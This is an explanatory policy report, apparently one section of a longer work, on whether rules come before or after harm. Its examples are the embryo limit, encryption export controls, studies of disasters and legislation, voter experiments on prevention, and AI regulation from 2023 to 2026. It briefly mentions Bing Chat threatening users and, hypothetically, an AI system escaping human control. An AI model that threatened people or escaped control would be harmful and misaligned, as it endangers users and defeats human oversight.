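The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British research body, has been reviewing the limit and brought together more than 100 members of the public to discuss it. The council planned to report in autumn 2026. In early December, its *Public dialogue* still presented the future of the limit as an open question.

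The Act's 14-day limit is easy to measure, but scientists disagree about what it covers, which makes it less useful. They can now grow embryo models, which are structures made from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and the limit does not clearly apply to these because they do not begin with fertilisation. British researchers have followed a voluntary code since 2024. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants Parliament to ban anyone from implanting the models in a person or an animal, but not to treat them as embryos. It says that interpreting the law that way has effectively halted such research in Australia.

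### Encryption and the limits of export control

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside government used it. Then academics, some of them with federal grants, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. This made encryption practical for banks, shops and eventually anyone with a computer.

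The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, feared that other countries would start using codes it could not break. Vermeer describes how it first tried to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. When that failed, it warned a professional engineering society that a conference on the subject would break arms export rules. After bad publicity and congressional hearings, the agency tried talking to academics in 1979, and for a while the two sides agreed on a limited security review of new research.

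The government went on treating encryption products as munitions, so companies needed permission to sell them abroad. It usually refused unless the encryption was weak or the company arranged for officials to obtain a spare key. The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of the key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper must try. In the 1990s the usual limit for mass-market software was 40 bits:

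2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion possible keys

In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit encryption key in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary workstations. A 128-bit key, which American companies could use in products sold at home, has roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

The controls applied only to exports, but they also weakened security in the United States. Selling two versions of a program was inconvenient, and many Americans used the weak one. Engineers also built "export-grade" encryption into common standards as an option, and it stayed there long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers use it. Vermeer reports that the same practice was implicated in flaws found in 2023 in a radio system used by police and emergency services in many countries.

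Knowledge of encryption spread despite the rules. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and people abroad soon had copies. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. The rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Foreign customers could buy strong encryption from competitors of American companies.

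Congress asked the National Research Council to study the problem, and in 1996 a committee of the council concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Software firms lobbied for change, and some judges ruled that computer code was a form of speech. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

Vermeer thinks the policy very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, since most people use whatever comes with their software. The NSA may have gained several years of readable messages, but the evidence is secret, so outsiders can assess only the policy's harms, not this benefit. Still, the people the agency most wanted to eavesdrop on had the strongest reason to find stronger encryption, and they were able to get it.

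### Why two of the rules held

| | Gene splicing | Embryo research | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small expert community | Yes, and it proposed the rules | Yes | In the 1970s, but not by the 1990s |
| Measurable limit | Partly: four levels, based on estimated risk | Yes: 14 days or the primitive streak | Yes: length of the key |
| Way to revise the rule | None until the end of 1978, then quick | Act of Parliament | Officials could change it, but resisted |
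| Control over users | Strong over grant holders, weak over companies | Strong: a licence for every project | Weak: anyone could copy the code |

Three cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, but they suggest that a measurable limit is not enough. Encryption key length was as easy to check as the number of days in the embryo research limit. But the key limit stayed at 40 bits while faster computers made 40-bit encryption weaker every year, and customers could get longer keys elsewhere.

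Control over users seems to have mattered more. A biologist in 1976 needed a laboratory and usually a federal grant, and an embryologist needs donated embryos and a licence, whereas someone who wanted strong encryption needed only a copy of a program. This control has since weakened somewhat in biology, as the tools have become cheaper and more widespread. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that babies had been born from human embryos whose genes he had edited. Scientists had called for a moratorium three years earlier, and Chinese rules forbade the work. Other researchers knew what he was doing and did not stop him. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

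It also helped when the people under the rules had some reason to accept them. Biologists feared harsher laws if they did nothing, and British embryologists had seen how close Parliament came to banning embryo research. American software companies had no such reason, because they expected the encryption rules only to lose them sales.

Making a rule easy to revise can also make it less reassuring. Once the NIH had a procedure for revising its gene-splicing rules, it could drop precautions within months, which suited a danger that experiments could measure. The 14-day limit on embryo research reassured people partly because it was hard to change, and Parliament cannot settle by experiment whether a 28-day limit would be wrong.

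## Studies of disasters and new law

Congress passed several of the laws described so far soon after people had died, but this does not show how often harm leads to new laws. Disasters are so common that anyone who looks back from a famous law for a cause will probably find one. Researchers have to start from the disasters instead and see what followed. Those who have done so mostly find a weaker connection than the histories suggest.

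### Why rules tend to wait for harm

Legislators can deal with only a few problems at a time, and they may expect little thanks from voters for preventing a disaster. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*, the American political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that run side by side. In the problem stream, people come to see something as a matter for government. In the policy stream, experts and officials develop proposals. The strongest proposals are technically workable and easy to carry out, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood.

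When the streams meet, a policy window opens, and people who have been promoting a proposal for years can present it as the answer to a current problem. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *During Disaster* (2021), Kingdon thought that statistics and reports often failed to get a problem noticed without "a little push", such as a disaster.

Kingdon's account predicts that a disaster will lead to a law only if somebody already has a workable proposal and the politics are favourable. The law may also fit the proposal better than it fits the disaster, as with the 1962 requirement that drug makers prove their products work. But the account is hard to test, because if no law follows a disaster, one can always say the politics were unfavourable.

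In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to study which events prompt new laws. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible harm. It affects a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He called such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether one will change anything.

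Such an event helps people who want change. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare summary of Birkland's work, news coverage makes existing policy look bad, and the groups who benefit from that policy have no time to prepare a flattering explanation. Their opponents also find it easier to recruit members and organise protests. If this is right, sudden, visible accidents should do more to change laws than harms that build up slowly.

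In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. After 14 years of deadlock over oil spills, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Birkland found that Three Mile Island, which did little visible damage and came when people had already taken sides on nuclear power, had less definite results. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that the COVID-19 pandemic did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and it spread over months. It still dominated Congress's agenda, so slow disasters can get attention if they become bad enough.

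Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a law-review article, summarises their explanation. Policymakers cannot follow everything, so they watch a few signals and ignore the rest. Mistakes build up in the ignored areas until they are too large to overlook. The government then makes sweeping and sometimes excessive changes, and a new period of stability begins.

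If this is right, very small and very large changes should both be more common than steady adjustment would produce, and Baumgartner and Jones have found this pattern in US federal budgets. The size of the reaction should also depend on how much has been ignored, not just on the latest accident. The reforms after the Grand Canyon collision fit this well, since they followed years of neglected warnings. However, the theory does not predict when the next large change will come.

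### Starting from the disasters

*Policy Shock* (2017), a book edited by four scholars at Duke University, compares how the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses in its ten case studies varied widely. At one extreme, governments made cosmetic changes that hid their inaction. Others gave firms stronger incentives to be careful, made them disclose more or tightened safety standards. Some reorganised the government itself. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the US Interior Department broke up the agency that had both collected money from offshore drilling and policed its safety.

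The editors wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis, so they chose cases in which some change followed. The book therefore cannot show how often crises lead to change. Its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), gives exceptions to the usual pattern of crisis followed by regulation. It suggests that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy did not lead to significant new regulation, and that Congress created its 1990 programme against acid rain without a crisis.

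Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, tested whether disasters change legislators' votes. He studied five: the discovery of toxic waste under homes at Love Canal in New York State, Three Mile Island, the Bhopal chemical leak in India, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez spill. He compared 15 votes in the US House of Representatives on bills connected to these disasters with the same representatives' votes on other environmental bills between 1973 and 2002. On average, representatives were less likely to take the environmentalist side on the disaster bills than on the others. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to shift towards the environmentalist side on the disaster bills.

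Kahn points out that environmentalists may propose more aggressive bills after a disaster, and such bills are harder to pass. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that disasters turn politicians against regulation. In November 1979 the House voted 254 to 135 against a six-month halt to new permits for building nuclear plants. But it voted 350 to 10 for a cheap response to Three Mile Island, which gave the nuclear regulator another $5 million to train inspectors.

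Legislators also have little time before the public loses interest. Kahn found that news coverage usually returned to normal within a couple of years. DeLeo and colleagues add that passing a law does not prove that anyone has learned from a disaster, since many such laws only increase funding for existing programmes.

The largest comparison, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), covers 85 countries that had promised to prepare better for floods, storms and other hazards. Each country had rated its own progress on 22 tasks from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the change in these ratings between 2007–11 and 2011–15 with the number of hazards each country had in the first period and the deaths and economic losses they caused. They measured all of these against what was normal for that country.

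About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually bad disasters reported no more than the others. If anything they reported slightly less, perhaps because rebuilding used up the money. Officials may not rate their own work reliably, and a disaster might lower a country's ratings by exposing weaknesses they had overlooked. Floods, unlike technological accidents, also have no manufacturer for a government to regulate. Still, if disasters regularly led to large reforms, the study should have found some sign of it.

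### Mass shootings and gun laws

American mass shootings are sudden, frightening and concentrated in one place, so they closely match Birkland's definition. In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Chen and Kappelman tested whether these shootings change how state legislators vote.

They began with about 15,000 state gun bills that the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, had classified as strengthening gun laws, weakening them or neither. From votes on these bills between 2011 and 2022, they gave each of 14,585 legislators a yearly score, λ. For any two legislators, the difference between their scores determines the probability, p, that the first is more supportive of gun control than the second:

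log(p / (1 − p)) = λ₁ − λ₂

On this scale, a difference of 1 means a probability of about 73%. Chen and Kappelman then adjusted the scores so they could be compared from year to year.

The researchers defined a mass shooting as one that killed at least four people in a public place and was unrelated to other crime. They had enough voting records to study 53 shootings, which took place in the districts of 90 legislators. They measured how much these legislators' scores changed after the shooting and subtracted the change among legislators who never had one in their district. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the shooting. The two groups' earlier votes gave no reason to doubt this.

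The average effect was close to zero. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.14 to +0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely legislators' scores vary. A small shift is possible, but a large average shift is very unlikely. Chen and Kappelman also found no significant effect among Democrats or Republicans, after school shootings or shootings that killed nine or more people, or among legislators up to 100 miles away.

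After a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, the local state senator, a Republican, helped to pass a strict gun law. News reports presented this as a response to the tragedy. His score on gun policy moved sharply towards gun control, but shifts of that size were also common among legislators with no shooting in their district.

The study subtracts any change that both groups share, so it would not detect the effect of a shooting that influenced legislators all over the country equally, as Sandy Hook might have done. It also measures only how legislators vote on the bills before them, and a disaster could change which bills come up for a vote.

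Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) found in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* that a mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in the state where it happened over the following year. Shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions, but in states with Republican legislatures, the number that loosened them doubled. So a disaster can put a problem on the agenda and still lead to looser rules, the opposite of what most theories predict, because each party has its own idea of the solution.

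Party pressure is a likely reason votes did not change. Chen and Kappelman interviewed five California legislators whose districts had had shootings. One Republican said party leaders had warned that each tweet about gun control would add $1 million to the cost of defending the seat. The researchers could not confirm this. American gun politics is also unusually polarised, so these results may not apply to a technology on which the parties have not taken sides.

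The evidence suggests that disasters reliably attract attention, but that attention leads to stricter rules mainly when a proposal is ready and no organised group is strong enough to block it. No study gives an overall rate at which harm leads to new rules, and such a figure would mean little because disasters and political systems vary so much.

### Are laws made in a crisis worse?

If disasters open only a brief window for new laws, legislators must write them in a hurry. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks this produces bad financial regulation. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argues that Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong, and so adopts ready-made proposals that often do not fit the problem. She says the laws are bound to contain mistakes because financial markets keep changing unpredictably,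 and that these mistakes last because the American system makes laws hard to repeal.

Her best-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at several large companies. The act tightened the rules on how firms govern themselves and check their accounts. Romano reviewed research on several of its main rules and concluded that there was little reason to expect them to help.

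Romano (2024), in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, tested part of her theory on 25 important US banking laws passed since 1914. She classified ten as crisis laws because Congress passed them during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end. She then measured how quickly federal banking regulations grew after each law. One measure was the number of restrictive words, such as "must", and another was the number of conditional words, which make a rule more complex.

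| Growth in banking regulations | After crisis laws | After other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive words, first year | 17% | 3% |
| Restrictive words, first two years | 26% | 10% |
| Complexity, first year | 17% | 3% |
| Complexity, first two years | 26% | 5% |

Crisis laws were clearly followed by more regulation, although these averages come from only five or six crisis laws and 11 others. But the number of restrictive words does not show whether the rules are bad, since a serious crisis may reveal that banks need more rules. Regulation also grows without a crisis. By Romano's figures, restrictive words increased by about 10% a year between 1961 and 1976, when there was no major banking crisis. The rate was similar around the Great Depression (12%) and the crisis of 2007–10 (11%), but only about 2% around the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

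*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* disputes the first two steps of Romano's argument. It examines seven major laws, from the one that created the Federal Reserve in 1913 to the pandemic relief act of 2020. Financial crises prompted some of them, but so did close elections, a pandemic and a huge bank merger. It also finds that supporters of a ready-made proposal usually have to change it a great deal to win enough votes in Congress. These seven cases show that Romano's "invariably" is too strong, but not that laws passed in a crisis work well.

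Other scholars accept that crises drive reform but have the opposite worry, that the rules will weaken once people forget the crisis and financial firms lobby the agencies that enforce them. Both dangers are real and call for different remedies. Romano wants laws passed in a crisis to expire after some years unless Congress renews them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) explains that this would let legislators review a law once they are calmer and better informed. But automatic expiry would also let an industry get rid of a good rule by blocking its renewal when few voters are paying attention. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force would avoid this, though Congress might ignore the results.

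Romano's criticism is a poor argument for waiting, because legislators who act before any disaster know even less about what might go wrong. But they have more time to think, so preparing proposals before a crisis seems the best way to avoid the hasty laws Romano describes.

### When companies control the evidence

Smoking and burning oil do most of their damage slowly, so neither produces a focusing event like a plane crash. Governments have to rely instead on evidence that builds up over time, and the companies that sell the products often know the most about them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the dates for both industries.

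In the early 1950s, researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The American Cancer Society reported a 52% higher death rate among smokers in 1954. The same year, cigarette makers began paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they privately funded confirmed the danger. "Doubt is our product," one tobacco executive said. The US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, officially linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964.

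The first federal rule followed in 1966 and required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this mild wording and against stronger proposals, including a bill in South Dakota to put a skull and crossbones on packets. The federal rule also prevented states from going further. In 1998 the four largest companies settled lawsuits with 52 state and territory attorneys general for an estimated $200–240 billion, to be paid over the next 25 years.

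In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main US association, told the institute that rising carbon dioxide would warm the planet and could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. In 1980 an engineer warned an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the danger. Exxon's own scientists also modelled the warming, and 63–83% of their projections proved accurate, but in public the company kept describing climate projections as speculative.

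*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that governments should make companies disclose what they know and have independent experts check it. To show how much delay can cost, it cites the Stern Review, a British government study. The Stern Review estimated the damage from unchecked climate change at 5% or more of world output each year, and the cost of cutting emissions at about 1%. Some economists thought the review gave too much weight to the distant future.

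Secrecy explains only part of the delay. The evidence that cigarettes caused cancer was public by 1964, and climate scientists were testifying to Congress by the late 1980s. Strong rules still took decades, because millions of people smoked, tobacco farmers voted and whole economies ran on oil. Better evidence would have given reformers an earlier start, but they would still have had to overcome this opposition. These cases are also notorious because the companies deceived the public, and the California report says it does not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

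### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" rules against it. Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of proof can stop governments from ever getting the evidence needed to meet it.

They first argue that the existing evidence is not a fair sample. AI companies decide what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and nobody can observe a kind of accident that has not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

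A government that waits for evidence before regulating may never see any, because companies have little reason to produce evidence against themselves. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later be used against them in court. A firm that follows such advice will have fewer records of its own dangers.

They therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list 15 aims for process rules, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess risks,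 reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is the best reply, partly because it concedes a lot. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead writers, was the first author of the article that Casper and colleagues criticise. The report accepts that evidence includes modelling, experiments and history as well as past harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive. It also recommends "evidence-generating" policies, many of which match the 15 aims.

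But it asks policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to the danger people already face from older technology. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only what a search engine would, restricting the chatbot achieves little. This test protects the public from expensive rules that would not make anyone safer. Casper and colleagues do not really refute it, because they also accept that uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules.

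The burden of process rules is still disputed. Casper and colleagues say the worst result of requiring developers to register large models is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is convincing for registration alone but less so for all 15 aims together, especially for small developers. The largest companies, however, have already promised to do some of these things voluntarily.

Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. This would reward careful firms, but it could also encourage companies to have lawyers write the documents. Aviation instead keeps near-miss reports confidential. AI regulators could combine these approaches by publishing companies' formal risk assessments while protecting individual employees who report mistakes.

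Marginal risk is also hardest to measure for the most novel dangers. Researchers can compare a chatbot's advice on poisons with what a search engine finds, but they have no older technology to compare with an AI system that escapes human control. Process rules can give regulators better test results and earlier warnings about such a danger, but regulators may still have to decide on a substantive rule before anyone can prove the danger is real.

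## Experiments on whether voters reward prevention

Politicians are more likely to prepare for a disaster if they expect voters to reward them for it. Political scientists have mostly tested whether voters do this by studying floods, storms and earthquakes, where a government can spend money on preparation or on relief afterwards. Election results suggest that American voters reward only relief, but when researchers ask people directly, most say they prefer prevention.

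### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,000 US counties. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

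Counties differ in many ways that affect how they vote, so the researchers compared each county with itself at other elections. They also allowed for national swings, the damage from recent disasters and the county's previous vote. They measured spending per person on a logarithmic scale. If relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained:

0.454 × [ln(10 + 1) − ln(1 + 1)] ≈ 0.77 percentage points

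At that rate, about $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that increasing preparedness spending by 1%, or $6.7 million, cut damage over the next election cycle by $49.4 million, about $7 for every dollar spent. Flood defences and similar works keep providing some protection after that, and counting those later savings brings the total to about $15 per dollar spent. This is an average for past projects, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

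Relief payments to individuals won votes, but relief spending on public work such as clearing debris did not. Voters may therefore value receiving money more than relief itself. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward grants to strengthen their own homes.

The study's main weakness is that it did not measure news coverage or what voters knew, so it cannot distinguish people who dislike preparedness from people who never heard about it. Governments also did not hand out the money at random. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief. The study adjusted for past votes, but officials may have favoured places where they were gaining support for other reasons.

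Disaster relief does not always win votes. *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?* finds that relief made no difference to incumbents' vote share in flooded parts of Croatia. The US government sent over $94 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the president's party still lost heavily in the next two elections.

Preparedness may sometimes win votes. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in counties with grants in 2000, relative to 1996, than elsewhere. The agency chose the communities, so they may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote. The programme was also unusually visible, which may be why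 people noticed it.

### What people say they want

An experiment can make prevention and relief equally visible. In *Prevention or relief?* (2026), a Stony Brook University study, American participants read about a fictional community threatened by a flood and rated a policy of either prevention or relief. The residents were described as either cooperative or uncooperative with the government. Participants did not support relief more than prevention. When the residents were uncooperative, support for relief fell somewhat but support for prevention did not, and participants preferred prevention. People seem to give more weight to whether victims are deserving when they judge relief than when they judge prevention.

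*Prevention or Relief?*, Kim's poster on what appears to be the same experiment, describes a sample of 397 people recruited online. Participants read about a governor who proposed to raise $80 million, about $100 per taxpayer, either to build a drainage canal or to restore the town. Those who read about the canal learned that the river would rise that year and do at least $100 million of damage. Nobody deciding on an early safety rule has such certainty. The experiment shows that people will pay to stop a disaster they know is coming, which is easier than paying to stop one that may never come.

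Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People who received no extra information gave preparedness $44.4 million on average. Those who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave it only $5.25 million more.

Even $44.4 million is a far larger share than preparedness actually gets. Bechtel and Mannino estimate that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. But people asked to divide money between two good causes often settle near the middle, so the answers may overstate how much respondents care about preparedness.

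The same participants considered a local dam that would save $20 million in a flood. On a scale from 10 to 100, average support was 63 when the dam cost $14 million and 68 when it cost $2 million. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly to the price.

Bechtel and Mannino also checked whether living through a disaster makes people want more preparedness. Disaster experience made no clear difference, whether measured by participants' own accounts or by records of damage in their counties. The most patient people allocated about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient. These are only correlations, but they count against the idea that voters learn to value prevention by suffering harm.

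Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found the strongest support for prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. They described relief as spending after a disaster and prevention as spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster", and asked which the government should put first. In 2021, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government chose prevention.

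These opinions were fairly firm. After participants had read arguments for both sides, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for putting relief first. Before seeing either idea in the survey, 30% of participants brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief.

Participants then rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. But participants knew almost nothing else about these governors, so disaster spending counted for much more than it would in a real campaign.

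Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and 82% of the 11 passed, compared with 75% of all measures put to voters this way. The difference amounts to about one measure, so it shows only that prevention is no less popular than other proposals. Some of the votes also followed disasters. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood defences. Experts had been warning about the state's levees for some time, but Healy and Malhotra think the danger became vivid only after Katrina.

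### Why support may not become votes

People answering a survey or voting on a ballot measure consider prevention directly, whereas voters in an election choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues, and may never learn which of them funded a flood wall. Voters also lose interest in prevention over time. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

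Prevention might win more votes if people felt its benefits at home, but the evidence is mixed. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez studied a programme in Mexico City that helped households cope with water shortages and concluded, as their title says, that *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*. But *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* finds that incumbents in California gained nothing when the state temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire.

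Voters may also doubt that prevention will work. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, tested this in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. In November 2018, 810 people in 36 villages each compared six pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament. Hartmann randomly varied seven facts about how each candidate had handled a flood, and measured how much each fact changed the chance that a villager would choose the candidate:

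| What the candidate did | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worked hard on a preparedness plan | +5 |
| Attended meetings to coordinate relief | +9 |
| Had a preparedness plan that limited the damage | +11 |
| Donated funds to the village | +12 |
| Visited the disaster site | +16 |
| Embezzled aid | −24 |

Villagers rewarded work on relief more than work on preparedness, but they rewarded a plan that limited the damage about as much as a donation. Hartmann concludes that they value effective prevention but expect efforts at prevention to fail. This is plausible, but he did not register the hypothesis in advance, and the experiment does not test it cleanly. Each description stated whether the plan had worked, so villagers did not have to guess. Hard work on a plan also earned the same small reward whether or not the plan had limited the damage. Visiting the victims won more support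 than reducing the harm, which is a more discouraging result for politicians.

Distrust is another possible reason. Hartmann describes a 2019 model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, in which voters cannot tell whether a prevention project is needed and corrupt politicians can profit from an unnecessary one. In the model, even an honest politician who spends on prevention looks suspicious. The evidence for this explanation is thin. In Malawi, a candidate's record of corruption did not change how much voters rewarded preparedness, and the Americans whom Gilens and colleagues surveyed did not consider the risk of misspent money an especially good reason to prefer relief.

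Some of the problem may lie with politicians. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. They told the public respondents how much their state spent on preparedness and relief and how much damage it had suffered. On average, according to Gilens and colleagues, people wanted about six times the current spending on both. Legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, and said they responded less to voters' views on preparedness. If politicians assume that prevention wins no votes, they will not campaign on it, and voters will have little chance to show that they would reward it.

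Of these explanations, lack of attention seems the best supported, because Americans favour prevention when someone describes it to them. It would also explain, without assuming that voters are hostile or foolish, why Healy and Malhotra found no electoral reward for prevention. But Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that information about past losses could increase support even without predictions, and people who want early rules for a new technology usually have no such losses to point to.

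### Surveys on regulating AI

The experiments above concern public spending, mostly on natural disasters. A safety rule is different because companies pay for it first, and voters may not notice the cost until prices rise or a product arrives late. Surveys about AI still find similarly broad support.

In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. It asked them to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%, including large majorities in both parties, while 9% chose speed. The question usefully made clear that rules might slow development. But it combined AI safety with data security, where much harm has already occurred, and Gallup did not ask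 whether the rules should come before the harm.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, came closer to that question in an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults. In the survey, 64% said developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. Requiring proof of safety first amounts to requiring approval in advance. However, few people will say they want something built before anyone has shown that it is safe, and the question did not mention what they might lose by waiting.

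The Pew Research Center used more neutral wording. In August 2024, it asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. The results, published in April 2025, showed that 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far. But 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. As with preparedness in Malawi, people may support regulation and still give politicians little credit for attempting it.

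None of these surveys asked people to weigh AI against other issues when choosing a candidate. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly any named AI. Legislatures can also go years without passing a rule that most people support. In most polls more than four in five Americans favour background checks on all gun buyers, but Congress has never required them, partly because opponents of gun control are more likely to vote on that issue alone.

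In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, says he thinks voters are unlikely to punish spending on prevention if it is not wasteful, has support from both parties and is clearly explained. Meeting these conditions may protect a politician from losing votes. But if both candidates support the same early rule, it gives voters who want it no reason to prefer either one.

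## What governments did about AI, 2023 to 2026

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want rules for AI, and between 2023 and 2026 governments had several kinds of reason to write them. Experts forecast dangers that nobody had yet seen, and developers demonstrated models with dangerous abilities. There were also near misses, and some people suffered actual harm. If governments treated AI as the US Congress treated medicines, harm should have produced most of the binding rules. The record is more mixed:

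| Trigger | Kind | Response | Time between | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns about AI behind a European proposal, April 2021 | Mostly forecast | EU AI Act in force, August 2024 | Over 3 years | Yes, in stages until 2028 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Capability | Biden order, October 2023 | 11 months | Partly, until January 2025 |
| Experts' warnings of catastrophe, May 2023 | Forecast | Laws in California, New York and Illinois, September 2025 to July 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Yes |
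| Sexual images made with Grok, January 2026 | Harm | EU ban on "nudifier" tools, June 2026 | 5 months | Yes, since December 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Capability | US order on voluntary review, June 2026 | 2 months | No |
| Weakness in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Near miss | US export controls on two models, June 2026 | Days | Yes, for about two weeks |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Limited harm | Bills in Congress, July 2026 | 1 week | Not passed |
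| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal, disclosed September 2026 | Limited harm | Australian plans for new rules, November 2026 | 2 months | Not yet |
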